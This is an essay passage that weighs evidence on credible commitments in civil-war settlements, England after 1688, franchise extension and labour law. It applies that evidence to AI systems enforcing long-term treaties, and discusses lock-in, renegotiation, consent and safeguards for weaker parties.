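Outsiders may also prefer to guarantee talks that are already going well. Walter checked the negotiation records for this and found that worries about security dominated the final stages of almost all the talks, which suggests that the guarantees mattered. But guarantors' choices are still poorly understood. Twenty years after Walter's study, Dwyer (2017) noted in *Window for Peace* that nobody had systematically studied how such guarantees come about.

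In *Committing to Peace* (2002), Walter extended the period to 1992. She found that 62% of negotiations to end civil wars produced a signed bargain, but the parties never carried out almost half of these bargains. She also weakened her claim slightly, saying that negotiations with outside help "almost always" succeeded. That help could be limited to verifying that the sides disarmed, without any promise to punish a breach, though the parties usually also had to guarantee each other a share of power in the new government.

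### Where peacekeepers go

*Does Peacekeeping Keep Peace?* (Fortna 2004), a larger study, gives less dramatic results. It covers 115 periods of peace during or after civil wars since 1944. War resumed after 42% of the periods without peacekeepers and 39% of those with them. On these figures, peacekeeping seems to have made little difference.

The comparison is misleading if peacekeepers go to the most dangerous places, much as a hospital's patients are sicker than other people. Fortna found that they often do. UN missions rarely followed a clear victory, which tends to produce a stable peace because the loser can't resume the war. Missions that relied on the consent of both sides were also less likely after a formal peace treaty than after an informal truce.

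Fortna therefore compared cases while adjusting for ten other factors, including how the war ended, how many people it killed and how developed the country was. From 1989 onwards, peacekeepers reduced the risk of a new war at any given time by almost 70% while they were present. If they also get credit for peace that held after they left, the reduction was 84%. For the whole period since the Second World War, the reduction while they were present was about 30%, and chance could easily explain it.

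The estimates for recent decades come from only 51 periods of peace, which is very few for a calculation with so many factors. Something Fortna could not measure, such as how tired the two sides were of fighting, might also have affected both the decision to send peacekeepers and the length of the peace.

Unarmed observers were at least as successful as heavily armed missions. After 1989, the risk of war was 81% lower with observers, 86% lower with traditional peacekeepers (who carry light weapons and use them only in self-defence), and a little under 50% lower with missions authorised to impose peace by force. These differences may not mean much, because there were only seven observer missions and the heavily armed missions went to wars with at least three factions. Still, if observers do this well, many governments and rebels may mainly need to know that the other side isn't preparing an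 attack. AI inspectors could help with that long before anyone trusted an AI system with weapons.

Peacekeepers tended not to go to countries with large armies. Nigeria, India, Mexico and the Philippines all resisted peacekeeping in their own civil wars, although they joined missions elsewhere. The only mission to a country with a larger army than the sample average was the one other states imposed on Iraq. The groups with the strongest opponents were therefore the least likely to get outside protection.

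Fortna measured whether war resumed, not what the weaker side received. By that measure, a lasting peace is a success even if the defeated group gets nothing. Across the whole period, a clear victory by one side lowered the risk of another war by roughly 70% to 90%, about as much as peacekeepers did after 1989. The study is good evidence that outsiders can help keep the peace, but it can't show whether they made it fairer.

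### The terms of the settlement

The terms of an agreement can also make it last. Mattes and Savun (2009), in *Fostering Peace After Civil War*, studied civil war agreements signed between 1945 and 2005. They distinguished terms that reduce each side's fear of being cheated, such as outside guarantees and shared government, from terms that make it harder to start fighting again, such as keeping the two armies apart. The second kind reduced the chance of another war. Among the terms that reduce fear, sharing political power looked the most promising.

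The result is hard to interpret because the two sides choose these terms themselves. A government that plans to attack will probably resist moving its army away from the front, so agreements that separate the armies may last partly because both sides already intended to keep them.

In *Information, Agreement Design, and the Durability of Civil War Settlements* (2010), Mattes and Savun argue that serious uncertainty about each side's military strength can remain after a war and cause the peace to fail. This qualifies Powell's argument that several years of fighting reveal most of what the sides need to know. Better verification might prevent some of these failures even if nobody enforced the terms.

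*The Duration of Civil War Peace Agreements* (2009) argues that power-sharing that is burdensome to the government and hard to carry out shortens the life of an agreement, because it gives the government more reason to back out. If so, more concessions don't necessarily make the weaker party more secure, and a deal that gives that party a real share of power needs better enforcement than one that gives it very little.

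A share of power in the new state can partly replace outside protection for the weaker party. Walter found that settlements with weak outside guarantees tended to spell out power-sharing in detail, while those with strong guarantees tended to leave the political terms vague. When Sudan's first civil war ended in 1972, the southern rebels' only outside guarantee was a promise of safety from the Ethiopian emperor, Haile Selassie. But the south also got its own government, a reliable share of tax revenue and half the officers and soldiers in the army's southern command. Lebanon's 1958 settlement offered little more than a four-member cabinet split between the two sides, but 14,000 American troops backed it.

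Sudan's peace counts as a success in Walter's study because it lasted more than five years, but Fortna lists it as having collapsed in 1983. In a review of outside interventions, the economist Dominic Rohner concludes that peacekeeping can play a key role if the people involved coordinate security guarantees, power-sharing and measures to build trust. In these cases, outside troops were mostly a temporary substitute for power that the weaker side would later hold itself.

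### The English Crown and its creditors

A ruler can also make a binding promise to his subjects if they can hold him to it. The best-known example is England after the revolution of 1688. Kings had often broken or rewritten the terms of their loans, so lenders were cautious and charged high interest. After the revolution, the Crown needed Parliament's consent to change taxes or the terms of a loan.

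In *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989), the political economists Douglass North and Barry Weingast argued that the Crown's settlement with Parliament made the Crown's promises believable. *The Enlightened Absolutists* (2026), an essay by a professor of political economy, explains why they called the settlement self-enforcing. Parliament could credibly threaten to remove a king who broke the terms, and it had agreed to fund the state if he kept them. Both sides therefore had reason to keep the bargain after making it, without an outside enforcer.

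North and Weingast supported their argument by comparing public finance before and after the revolution. Government debt grew from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, while the interest rate on new long-term loans fell from 14% in the early 1690s to roughly half that by the end of the decade. Lenders apparently thought the new government was much more likely to repay them. But this is one country without a comparison group. During the same years, England was also fighting an expensive war with France, which increased its need to borrow, and adopting Dutch methods of public finance.

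The creditors were in a strong position when they got this promise, because the king needed their money and Parliament had just replaced his predecessor. Many people with money to lend were also well represented in Parliament. Poorer English people had no loans to withhold and no votes, and the settlement did much less for them. This case supports the claim that binding a powerful ruler can benefit both sides, but it is little evidence that doing so helps people the ruler doesn't need.

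### The vote as a promise

In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) considered people who had much less to offer. They asked why nineteenth-century European elites gave poorer men the vote when they could have calmed unrest by handing out money. They argued that a payment made during a crisis doesn't guarantee any more once the crisis is over, whereas voters can demand money every year.

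In a simplified example, the poor can threaten a revolution in one year out of ten, and the rich can pay them at most 60 units in such a year and pay nothing in other years. During a crisis, the poor can therefore expect 60 units now and an average of 6 in each of the next 19 years, or 174 in total. If a revolution would bring them 12 units a year, or 240 over the same 20 years, these payments won't prevent it. Giving the poor the vote will prevent it if they can use the vote to obtain 15 units every year, or 300 in total.

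If the poor can instead threaten a revolution every second year, the rich have to keep paying, and the expected total without the vote rises to 630 units. The poor then have no reason to revolt, so the rich don't need to share power. Acemoglu and Robinson used this reasoning to suggest why Germany, which had a powerful socialist movement, provided welfare before it became fully democratic. A group whose strength is temporary has a greater need for a lasting commitment, and it has to get one while it is still strong.

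They supported the model with histories of Britain, France, Germany and Sweden, where reform often followed unrest. In Britain, inequality began to fall in the decades after Parliament extended the vote. The study does not separate the effect of the vote from the effects of industrial growth, education or trade unions, so its main contribution is the model's explanation.

The vote also differs from an ordinary promise to redistribute a set amount, because the elite gave poorer men some of the power to decide, which those men could use again at the next election. If an AI enforcer guaranteed the same 15 units a year but left all political power with the elite, the payments might be just as safe, but the poor would have no say if their needs changed.

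### Criminal penalties for workers who quit

Enforcement has also held down the weaker party's wages. Under Britain's Master and Servant laws, a worker who broke an employment contract committed a crime and could go to prison, while an employer who did so usually faced only a civil claim. Parliament abolished the criminal penalties in 1875.

Naidu and Yuchtman (2013), in *Coercive Contract Enforcement*, compared prosecutions across counties with changes in the prices of textiles, iron and coal. When prices rose, employers in those industries needed more labour, workers could find better pay elsewhere, and prosecutions increased. Employers evidently used the law to keep workers when those workers had the best chance of leaving.

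After 1875, wages rose more in counties that had previously had more prosecutions. Wages also responded more strongly to changes in the demand for labour. This fits the view that the penalties had let employers pay less than they would have in an open market.

The wage rise does not prove that every worker gained from repeal. Suppose the market wage is 20 shillings a week in good years and 10 in bad ones, and the two are equally common. A worker who dislikes risk might prefer a steady 14, even though the average is 15. But he would be tempted to leave in the good years, and an employer who expected that would not pay him 14 in the bad ones. A penalty for leaving makes the arrangement possible. Naidu and Yuchtman interpret the law in a similar way, as letting workers commit to contracts with lower but less volatile wages.

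The contracts may therefore have helped some of the workers they restrained. It is less clear that workers needed the threat of prison to get this benefit, or that they would have chosen the same terms if they had been equally able to punish employers. Counties with many prosecutions could have differed in other ways that affected later wages. Parliament relaxed the law on picketing in the same year, for instance, which may have helped workers bargain.

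Parliament had given the vote to many urban working men in 1867, only eight years before it abolished the penalties. That doesn't prove that their votes caused the repeal, but it is an example of people gaining political power and then getting rid of a form of enforcement used against them. If an AI system enforced a treaty against the weaker side, that side could do the same only if it had a way to change the treaty.

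### Offers that nobody can refuse

In a laboratory, researchers can remove the weaker side's leverage and leave everything else the same. In *Fairness in Simple Bargaining Experiments*, Forsythe and colleagues (1994) had students divide sums of $5 or $10. In the ultimatum game, one student proposed a division and the other could reject it, leaving both with nothing. In the dictator game, the other student had to accept the division.

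In experiments with real money, students in the ultimatum game offered close to half on average. Dictators dividing $10, whose recipients could not refuse, gave a little under a quarter on average, and about one in five gave nothing. Some dictators were clearly generous, but fear of rejection explained much of what recipients got in the ultimatum game. Dictators also gave more when the money was hypothetical, so asking people how much they would share may be a poor way to predict their behavior.

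These were small groups of students dividing money they hadn't earned, and a government might behave very differently. The comparison still matters for commitment devices because a device can turn one game into the other. If the stronger party can make the weaker one commit in advance to accept any offer, the weaker party loses the power to refuse, which made the first group of offers so much better.

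Kimbrough, Rubin, Sheremeta and Shields (2015), in *Commitment problems in conflict resolution*, tested what happens when nobody enforces a settlement. Participants could use a procedure to settle a dispute, but whoever disliked the result could ignore it and fight, as the loser of Powell's raffle could. Many still accepted the result, and there was less fighting than the theory of commitment problems predicts for people who care only about their own payoffs.

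The researchers also varied whether a group had to use the procedure, could choose it freely or had to pay to use it. Groups that paid were much more likely to respect the result, presumably because people who planned to ignore it didn't want to pay. But charging also led to more conflict overall, because some groups didn't use the procedure. An expensive AI arbitrator might likewise attract unusually trustworthy parties and deter those that most need it.

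These participants played for modest sums, and a dissatisfied player could always choose to fight. A weaker party that has disarmed can't fight, so the stronger side has less reason to accept a result it dislikes. The experiment suggests that cooperation without an enforcer is more common than simple theory predicts, but it is weak evidence that a disarmed group could rely on such cooperation.

### From human guarantors to AI systems

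According to Walter, a foreign guarantor is believable if it has an interest in keeping its promise, enough force to punish either side, and a way to show that it will act. Her examples of suitable interests are old colonial ties, investments and alliances. The same interests can make a guarantor dangerous. Syria's troops, which count as a strong guarantee in her study, stayed in Lebanon until 2005.

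An AI enforcer need not have a colonial past or investments to protect. Such ties can bias a foreign government, but they also gave rebels one reason to believe it would act. With an AI enforcer, the parties would have to rely on the inspections and tests described earlier for evidence that it will follow its instructions. The companies and governments that supply its chips and electricity would still have their own interests.

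Human guarantors can also leave. Outside forces withdrew from Laos and Vietnam after the settlements of the 1970s, and fighting soon resumed in both countries. Walter thinks these forces did little to support the peace because everyone knew they would leave. An AI system would not face voters who wanted the troops home, so it could plausibly make a much longer commitment.

But most of the successful guarantors didn't have to stay long. They protected people through a dangerous transition, and then the former enemies were supposed to rely on a shared army, elections or their own regional government. The weaker party in the ten-year example, however, needs protection for as long as the stronger one owes it anything. None of these cases shows whether an outside enforcer can permanently replace the weaker party's own power.

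None of the guarantors was perfect, and some were quite small. Nicaragua's 1989 settlement was backed by 260 unarmed UN peacekeepers and 800 Venezuelan paratroopers. But in the Argentine experiment with rulers and citizens, only a large increase in commitment made much difference. This may be because Nicaragua's two sides already wanted to stop fighting and needed reassurance more than force. An imperfect AI monitor could be useful in such a case, but it would probably do less for people whose government would rather defeat them.

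Outside enforcement is hardest to extend from small countries to great powers. Britain was far stronger than either side in Zimbabwe, and Ethiopia was stronger than either side in Sudan. No outsider could guarantee a treaty against the United States or China, and the record of peacekeeping suggests that even much weaker states refuse outside enforcers when they can. A great power would have to help build the system that restrains it, which makes England after 1688 a better comparison than Zimbabwe. The Crown accepted limits because people inside the country could remove it or withhold its money.

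*The Enlightened Absolutists* applies this comparison to AI companies. Anthropic has published a constitution that instructs its model, Claude, not to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize illegitimate power. The essay points out that Anthropic also writes, interprets and enforces the document, and can rewrite it. It compares this to the rule of Frederick the Great of Prussia, who believed in religious tolerance and a free press but left no structure to bind his successors.

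The essay proposes an external board of five to seven members that could see internal deliberations and delay a model's release by 90 days. A board vote or an employee petition could trigger the delay. The enforcer could be a private body, as long as the company could not dismiss it or rewrite the contract alone. The essay argues that companies have to accept such limits before they build systems powerful enough to escape outside control. For now, they need employees and investors, who could refuse to work for or fund them unless they accept the limits.

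## Agreements that can never be reopened

British workers escaped the criminal penalties for quitting because Parliament could repeal the law. An AI enforcer ordered never to change the terms would leave no such way out. An enforcer strong enough to hold a great power to a generous promise could also hold a weak party to terrible terms long after everyone who signed them had died.

Strict enforcement doesn't by itself make an agreement hard to change. A tenant may be unable to break a one-year lease, but he and his landlord can cancel it at any time if they both want to, and it ends after a year if they don't.

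The ban on mining in Antarctica is much harder to change. It came into force in 1998, and until 2048 the states that make decisions under the Antarctic Treaty can lift it only by unanimous agreement. After that, according to ASOC's *The Antarctic Treaty*, any of them can call a review conference, where a three-quarters majority can adopt changes. But no change takes effect until all 26 of the original decision-making states accept it. The ban does not expire in 2048, though many people believe it does. The Australian Antarctic Division's *Twenty five years of the Protocol on Antarctic environmental protection* (2016) describes a resolution in which governments corrected this mistake and reaffirmed the ban.

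A permanent agreement would stay in place even if all 26 governments wanted to end it. Writers on the long-term future call this lock-in. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill finds the term awkward because it suggests a state that nobody could leave, when the people in power may be able to change things but never choose to. This distinction matters little to a weaker party that has no say.

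If a treaty can be changed whenever both sides agree, the stronger party could pressure the weaker one into accepting worse terms by cutting off trade that the treaty doesn't cover. The enforcer would then have to decide whether the weaker party had agreed freely. If the enforcer refuses all changes, it never has to decide this, and the stronger party has less to gain from applying pressure.

### How AI could keep terms unchanged

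In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AI could keep an institution pursuing the same goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. The institution would need to remember the goals exactly, apply them to new situations and defend itself.

Writing preserves intentions poorly because readers can't question a text about situations its writers never imagined. Nobody can find out what the Bible's writers would have thought about the moral problems that new technologies raise. The parties to a treaty could instead store an AI system that had questioned them at length about what they meant and how to handle borderline cases.

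They could also keep many identical copies of it. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of an error in a particular digit between one check and the next, and the institution goes by the majority. With three copies, the majority is wrong about 0.03% of the time, and with nine, about once in 80 million checks. This works only if the errors are independent. The institution would therefore store the copies far apart, so that no single earthquake could destroy them all.

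Applying old terms to new situations without changing the terms is harder. The AI systems that do a treaty's daily work have to keep learning, and what they learn might alter their goals. For an important question, the institution could start a fresh copy of the original judge and tell it only what it needed to know. It could also give several copies the facts in different orders and let them compare conclusions, so that the ruling didn't depend on how somebody had presented the evidence. MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton what the US Constitution means, instead of leaving it to the Supreme Court.

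A judge like this would protect a weaker party from lawyers who find new meanings in old words. Suppose a treaty promises the weaker party a tenth of what the stronger party's factories produce. Fifty years later, the stronger party moves production into orbit and claims its machines there aren't factories. A judge that remembered the negotiations would probably reject that claim. But if the stronger party had done most of the talking while the judge was learning, the judge would preserve that party's understanding of the deal just as faithfully.

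According to Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, an institution that already had unchallenged military and economic power might be able to defend itself just by stopping others from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival of similar strength or settling parts of space beyond its reach. They think it could afford to have an AI system watch every person, though this would probably be unnecessary. In 2022, $10 an hour rented about as much computing power as a human brain uses, if not more, and they expected the price to fall.

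Making an agreement permanent in this way depends on demanding assumptions. AI must be able to do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any person. Somebody must also find out how to give it the intended goals, which is easier because the systems needn't be smarter than people and a dominant institution could afford slow, expensive methods. Finally, a large majority of the world's economic and military powers must agree to set up the institution and arm it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that this is feasible but say much less about how likely anyone is to do it.

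They are more confident that an institution could preserve information and fend off threats than that it could keep its AI systems' goals stable, because they can't rule out every way those goals might drift. If the institution's judges couldn't answer certain questions consistently, it could keep those questions from arising by halting technological progress or even philosophy. If it halted technological progress, a weaker party bound to it would lose any chance of catching up, however large that party's annual share.

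Their case is much more detailed than earlier ones. Holden Karnofsky called his own main discussion of the subject "pretty hand-wavy" in *Weak point in most important century lock in*, on Cold Takes. But their case is still an argument about what should be possible, and nobody has yet observed an AI system's goals over even a few decades of continuous learning.

Past regimes are an imperfect guide because AI could remove many of the reasons they fell. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years before foreign armies destroyed it, and other regimes have collapsed when their own soldiers stopped obeying. MacAskill also emphasises that leaders who never die could hold power and keep the same values indefinitely, but soldiers that never disobey would probably help most dictators more than a longer life would. *AGI and Lock-in* mentions a then-unpublished analysis by the researcher Anders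 Sandberg, which indicated that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged.

### Permanence without a world government

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman mostly describe one dominant institution, but MacAskill argues that two countries could also bind themselves indefinitely. The countries would need to verify that every military and law-enforcement AI system and robot on both sides was loyal to the treaty. Each country could then keep its own forces, with no need for a joint enforcer.

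A government could also become permanent in stages. If it is secure for ten years, it can use that time to make itself secure for the next twenty, then for forty. MacAskill calls the point at which this becomes self-sustaining "lock-in escape velocity". Suppose each stage lasts twice as long as the one before. If every stage has a 10% chance of failing, the government has only a 35% chance of surviving the first ten stages, which cover 10,230 years, and it will fall eventually. But if the first stage has a 10% chance of failing and the risk halves with each stage, the government has about an 81% chance of never falling. More than half of the total risk comes in the first two stages, so a weaker party that wants to object should do so early.

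Some outcomes could become permanent without any treaty. MacAskill notes that if a star system is much easier to defend than to conquer, whoever gets it first might keep it for good. A first-come, first-served rule would favour whoever was most powerful at the time, and an auction would favour the richest. Weaker parties could buy a share later, but only at the owners' price.

### Reopening good and bad terms

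The two parties can divide 100 units a year if they make a deal. Without one, the stronger party gets 70 and the weaker one 5. Suppose they sign either a good deal that gives the weaker party 25 or a bad one that gives it 6. Later the stronger party's no-deal payoff rises to 90 and the weaker party's falls to 1, leaving a surplus of 9. If they renegotiate from these new payoffs and split the surplus equally, the weaker party gets 5.5.

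| Weaker party's first terms | Never reopened | Reopened under the new balance of power | Reset by an impartial body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good deal | 25 | 5.5 | 17.5 |
| Bad deal | 6 | 5.5 | 17.5 |

The weaker party loses 19.5 units if a good deal is reopened, and reopening a bad deal doesn't help it. An impartial body could improve the bad deal for the weaker party, but only by splitting the gains measured from the original no-deal payoffs, as in the last column. If the body used the new no-deal payoffs, it would award the weaker party 5.5 units.

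The good deal also needs a much stronger enforcer, because the stronger party gets 75 units a year under it and could get 90 by escaping. Under the bad deal, the stronger party gets 94 and the weaker party gets 6 instead of 1. Neither side wants to leave, so the bad deal would last even without enforcement.

If the weaker party recovers, the bad deal locks it into less than it would get with no deal. Suppose the no-deal payoffs move to 50 and 30 instead. The weaker party would now get 40 units from an equal split of the surplus and 30 from no deal, but a permanent enforcer would hold it to 6. A weaker party therefore has good reason to avoid permanent terms if it expects to catch up, but should want them if it expects to fall further behind and the terms are good.

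What happens when talks fail matters as much as whether the parties can hold talks. The table assumes that the old deal lapses when the parties reopen it. If the old terms continued until both sides accepted new ones, a weaker party with 25 units could refuse to change them, and a stronger party could refuse to raise a weaker party's share above 6.

The parties could also make the procedure for changing the terms permanent and leave the terms open. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think it may be good for an institution to resist every change except those that come from a few accepted sources, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. This would resemble the extension of the franchise in nineteenth-century Europe if the weaker party had enough votes to affect the outcome. But if votes were allocated by wealth or military strength, whichever party had become stronger could use the procedure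 to change the terms in its favor.

### Whether the weaker party really agreed

People usually justify holding someone to a bad bargain by saying that he agreed to it, but courts make exceptions. They may release a person from a contract he signed because of a wrongful threat (duress), or one that rested on a serious error about the facts (mistake). They may also refuse to enforce terms that are grossly unfair to someone who had little real choice (unconscionability). Moorhouse, in his Forethought paper on early deals, notes that these doctrines cover only fairly extreme cases and that poor judgement alone isn't enough.

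Duress is a particular problem for permanent agreements because the weaker party may have accepted permanence only because it was threatened. A shopkeeper who signs away his shop at gunpoint can go to court once the gunman has left. A small country that signs a treaty under threat may have no such remedy, because the treaty can also appoint the enforcer and instruct it never to hear the complaint. Any exception for duress would have to be in the enforcer's instructions from the start, when the party making the threats had the most influence over them.

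Ignorance can do similar damage without a threat. In the 1990s, the Russian government gave every citizen an equal voucher for a share of the national wealth. According to Moorhouse, most people were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about stock markets, so they sold their vouchers almost immediately for trivial sums. A small number of insiders ended up with much of the wealth. The doctrines don't fit this case well, because the buyers hadn't caused the inflation and a seller who needed food may have understood the price. Countries in debt might similarly sell their claims on resources that only advanced AI could make valuable.

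Some ignorance makes deals fairer, however. The economist John Harsanyi showed in 1955 that rational people who didn't know what position in society they would have would choose arrangements that maximised a weighted sum of everyone's welfare. Moorhouse suggests that deals made before anyone knows who will win the race for advanced AI could be fairer for a similar reason. But a party that doesn't know what the prize is worth may sell its share for almost nothing. Both kinds of uncertainty are greatest early on, so signing early could make the terms more or less fair. The terms will also be less fair if one party understands the stakes much better than the other.

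People not yet born can't consent to an agreement, but that doesn't rule out binding them to it. They also inherit debts and borders, and many would rather inherit a treaty than a war. Normally, though, later generations can change what they inherit. MacAskill observes that the values of the American founders have lasted over 250 years in a modified form. The original Constitution protected slavery, for example, and a perfect enforcer of that text would have stopped later Americans from abolishing it by amendment.

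Asking later generations whether they approve may not help either. MacAskill expects most future beings to be AI systems whose makers can choose their preferences, and thinks parents may eventually be able to choose their children's preferences too. A ruler could then create a population that sincerely supported the regime. If the stronger party had shaped the weaker party's descendants in this way, their approval would not be evidence that the terms were fair.

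### Expiry dates and staged renegotiation

An expiry date limits how long a mistake can last, but it can weaken the deal if the stronger party has delivered too little by then. In the ten-year example, suppose the stronger party pays 100 units in year one and 50 in each later year, and an enforcer guarantees the payments until the treaty ends. If the treaty ends after year four, the weaker party gets 250 units, less than the 300 it expects from fighting at once, so it fights. If the treaty ends after year five, the weaker party gets 300 and has no reason to fight.

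An expiry date is much worse for a promise of safety, because a disarmed party needs protection as long as it stays disarmed. Moorhouse adds that as the date approaches, the parties might race for the strongest bargaining position, which could make the original deal break down. The stronger party could also exploit the date by limiting its payments to five years while the weaker party promises never to rearm. The weaker party should at least insist that both obligations end together.

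Moorhouse also considers negotiating in stages. The first deal might cover only resources that will be useful within about 20 years, and commit the parties to negotiating over the rest nearer the end of that period. His precedent is the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which provided for a review after 30 years, partly because the signatories didn't know how valuable Antarctica's resources would be. He says the review provision arguably made the treaty possible.

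The Antarctic Treaty is a poor precedent for letting a deal lapse, because it has no fixed duration and could last indefinitely without renewal, as the historian Peter Beck explains in *Fifty years on*. The preamble of *The Antarctic Treaty* (1959) includes the words "for ever". Yet many people thought the treaty would end in 1991, including two of the diplomats who had worked on it. The foreword to a study by Frank Klotz, written before that date, warned of major revision and possibly the treaty's elimination. Nobody held a review, and the governments issued a statement celebrating the treaty's success. The 1991 review date did little harm to the agreement, but it caused years of doubt.

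Weaker states also had less access to the review. The Antarctic Treaty, as printed in Gesetzblatt der DDR (1975), East Germany's law gazette, lets only states with decision-making rights request it. According to NTI's *Antarctic Treaty*, 29 of the 54 parties have those rights. The treaty also froze the seven territorial claims without settling them, and no claimant has renounced its claim.

Antarctica shows why it can be useful to leave terms open for a while. In 1988 governments finalised an agreement that would have allowed mining under careful regulation. Australia and France refused to bring it into force and pushed for a ban instead, which governments signed in 1991, as the Australian Antarctic Division recounts. An enforcer that had made the 1988 terms permanent would have prevented the ban.

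Negotiating in stages reduces a deal's credibility only slightly if the old terms continue whenever talks fail. If they lapse, the weaker party returns to the position shown in the third column of the table. Moorhouse accepts that a party that has grown stronger by the second round will get better terms, which would destroy much of the benefit of an early deal. A stronger party could exploit this by being generous in the first stage, when little is at stake, and leaving the most valuable resources for later. The Antarctic case is not a test of this danger, because governments there mainly wanted to deny their rivals an advantage.

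### Caps, tests and a judge from the future

Moorhouse thinks a cap may be a more robust safeguard. For example, a rule might stop individuals from committing more than 10% of their eventual claim on future resources. Under a similar cap, a Russian family could have sold only a tenth of its voucher. A cap limits how much anyone can promise, but the promises it allows are no less credible.

Limiting how much each side can promise may lose less of a deal's value than one would expect. In Moorhouse's example, two great powers have even odds of winning 10,000 units. Suppose each could promise the other at most 10% of its winnings. If both value units logarithmically, the capped deal is worth as much to each as a certain 3,000 units, compared with 100 for no deal and 5,000 for an equal split, because most of the benefit comes from making sure that the loser gets something.

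A stronger party might cite the cap as a reason to keep the other 90%, so weaker parties should prefer a limit on what they can sign away over a limit on what others can promise them. The cap also has to apply over a lifetime. If a buyer could take 10% of the owner's remaining claim each year, the owner would have only about 12% of the original claim after 20 years.

A test of understanding would let people enter a deal only if they could show they knew what they were giving up. It would hardly reduce the deal's credibility and might even increase it, since a party that had passed would find it harder to plead ignorance later. But the test doesn't help a hungry seller who understands the price, or the subjects of a dictator who passes easily and then signs away their share. A stronger party that wrote the questions could coach the people it wanted to sign and fail those who had good advice.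 Moorhouse acknowledges that people already disagree about how strict the standard should be for euthanasia and organ donation.

The parties could also agree to cancel the deal if a particular future AI model judged that it had been a bad idea from the start. Moorhouse expects people to understand much more by then, and thinks AI could help judge such claims fairly. The model would have to distinguish a real mistake from bad luck, since someone who insured a house that never burned down may regret paying the premium without having made a mistake.

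This safeguard reduces credibility the most, because either side might get the deal cancelled when it shouldn't be. In the ten-year example, the weaker party needed a two-in-three chance of receiving the promised 300 units. If the enforcer is 80% reliable, the weaker party can accept at most a one-in-six chance that the model will wrongly cancel the deal. If the chance is higher, the weaker party does better to fight at once.

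The stronger party could exploit the clause by influencing how companies train the future model or choosing among several candidates. The parties could prevent this by storing a model when they sign, but that model would lack the later knowledge that made the idea attractive. They could instead let only the weaker party ask for a ruling. That would remove the stronger party's easiest way to escape a generous deal, though the stronger party might still pressure the weaker one into asking.

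Even a correct ruling could leave the weaker party worse off, because cancelling the bad deal in the table would cut its payoff from 6 units to the no-deal payoff of 1. The model would therefore need the authority to set new terms and an enforcer willing to impose them on the stronger party. Moorhouse also notes that a voluntary clause does little for the people most likely to make a disastrous deal, because they may not think to include one. He suggests a law could require it, but no legislature can impose such a law on a great power that refuses it.
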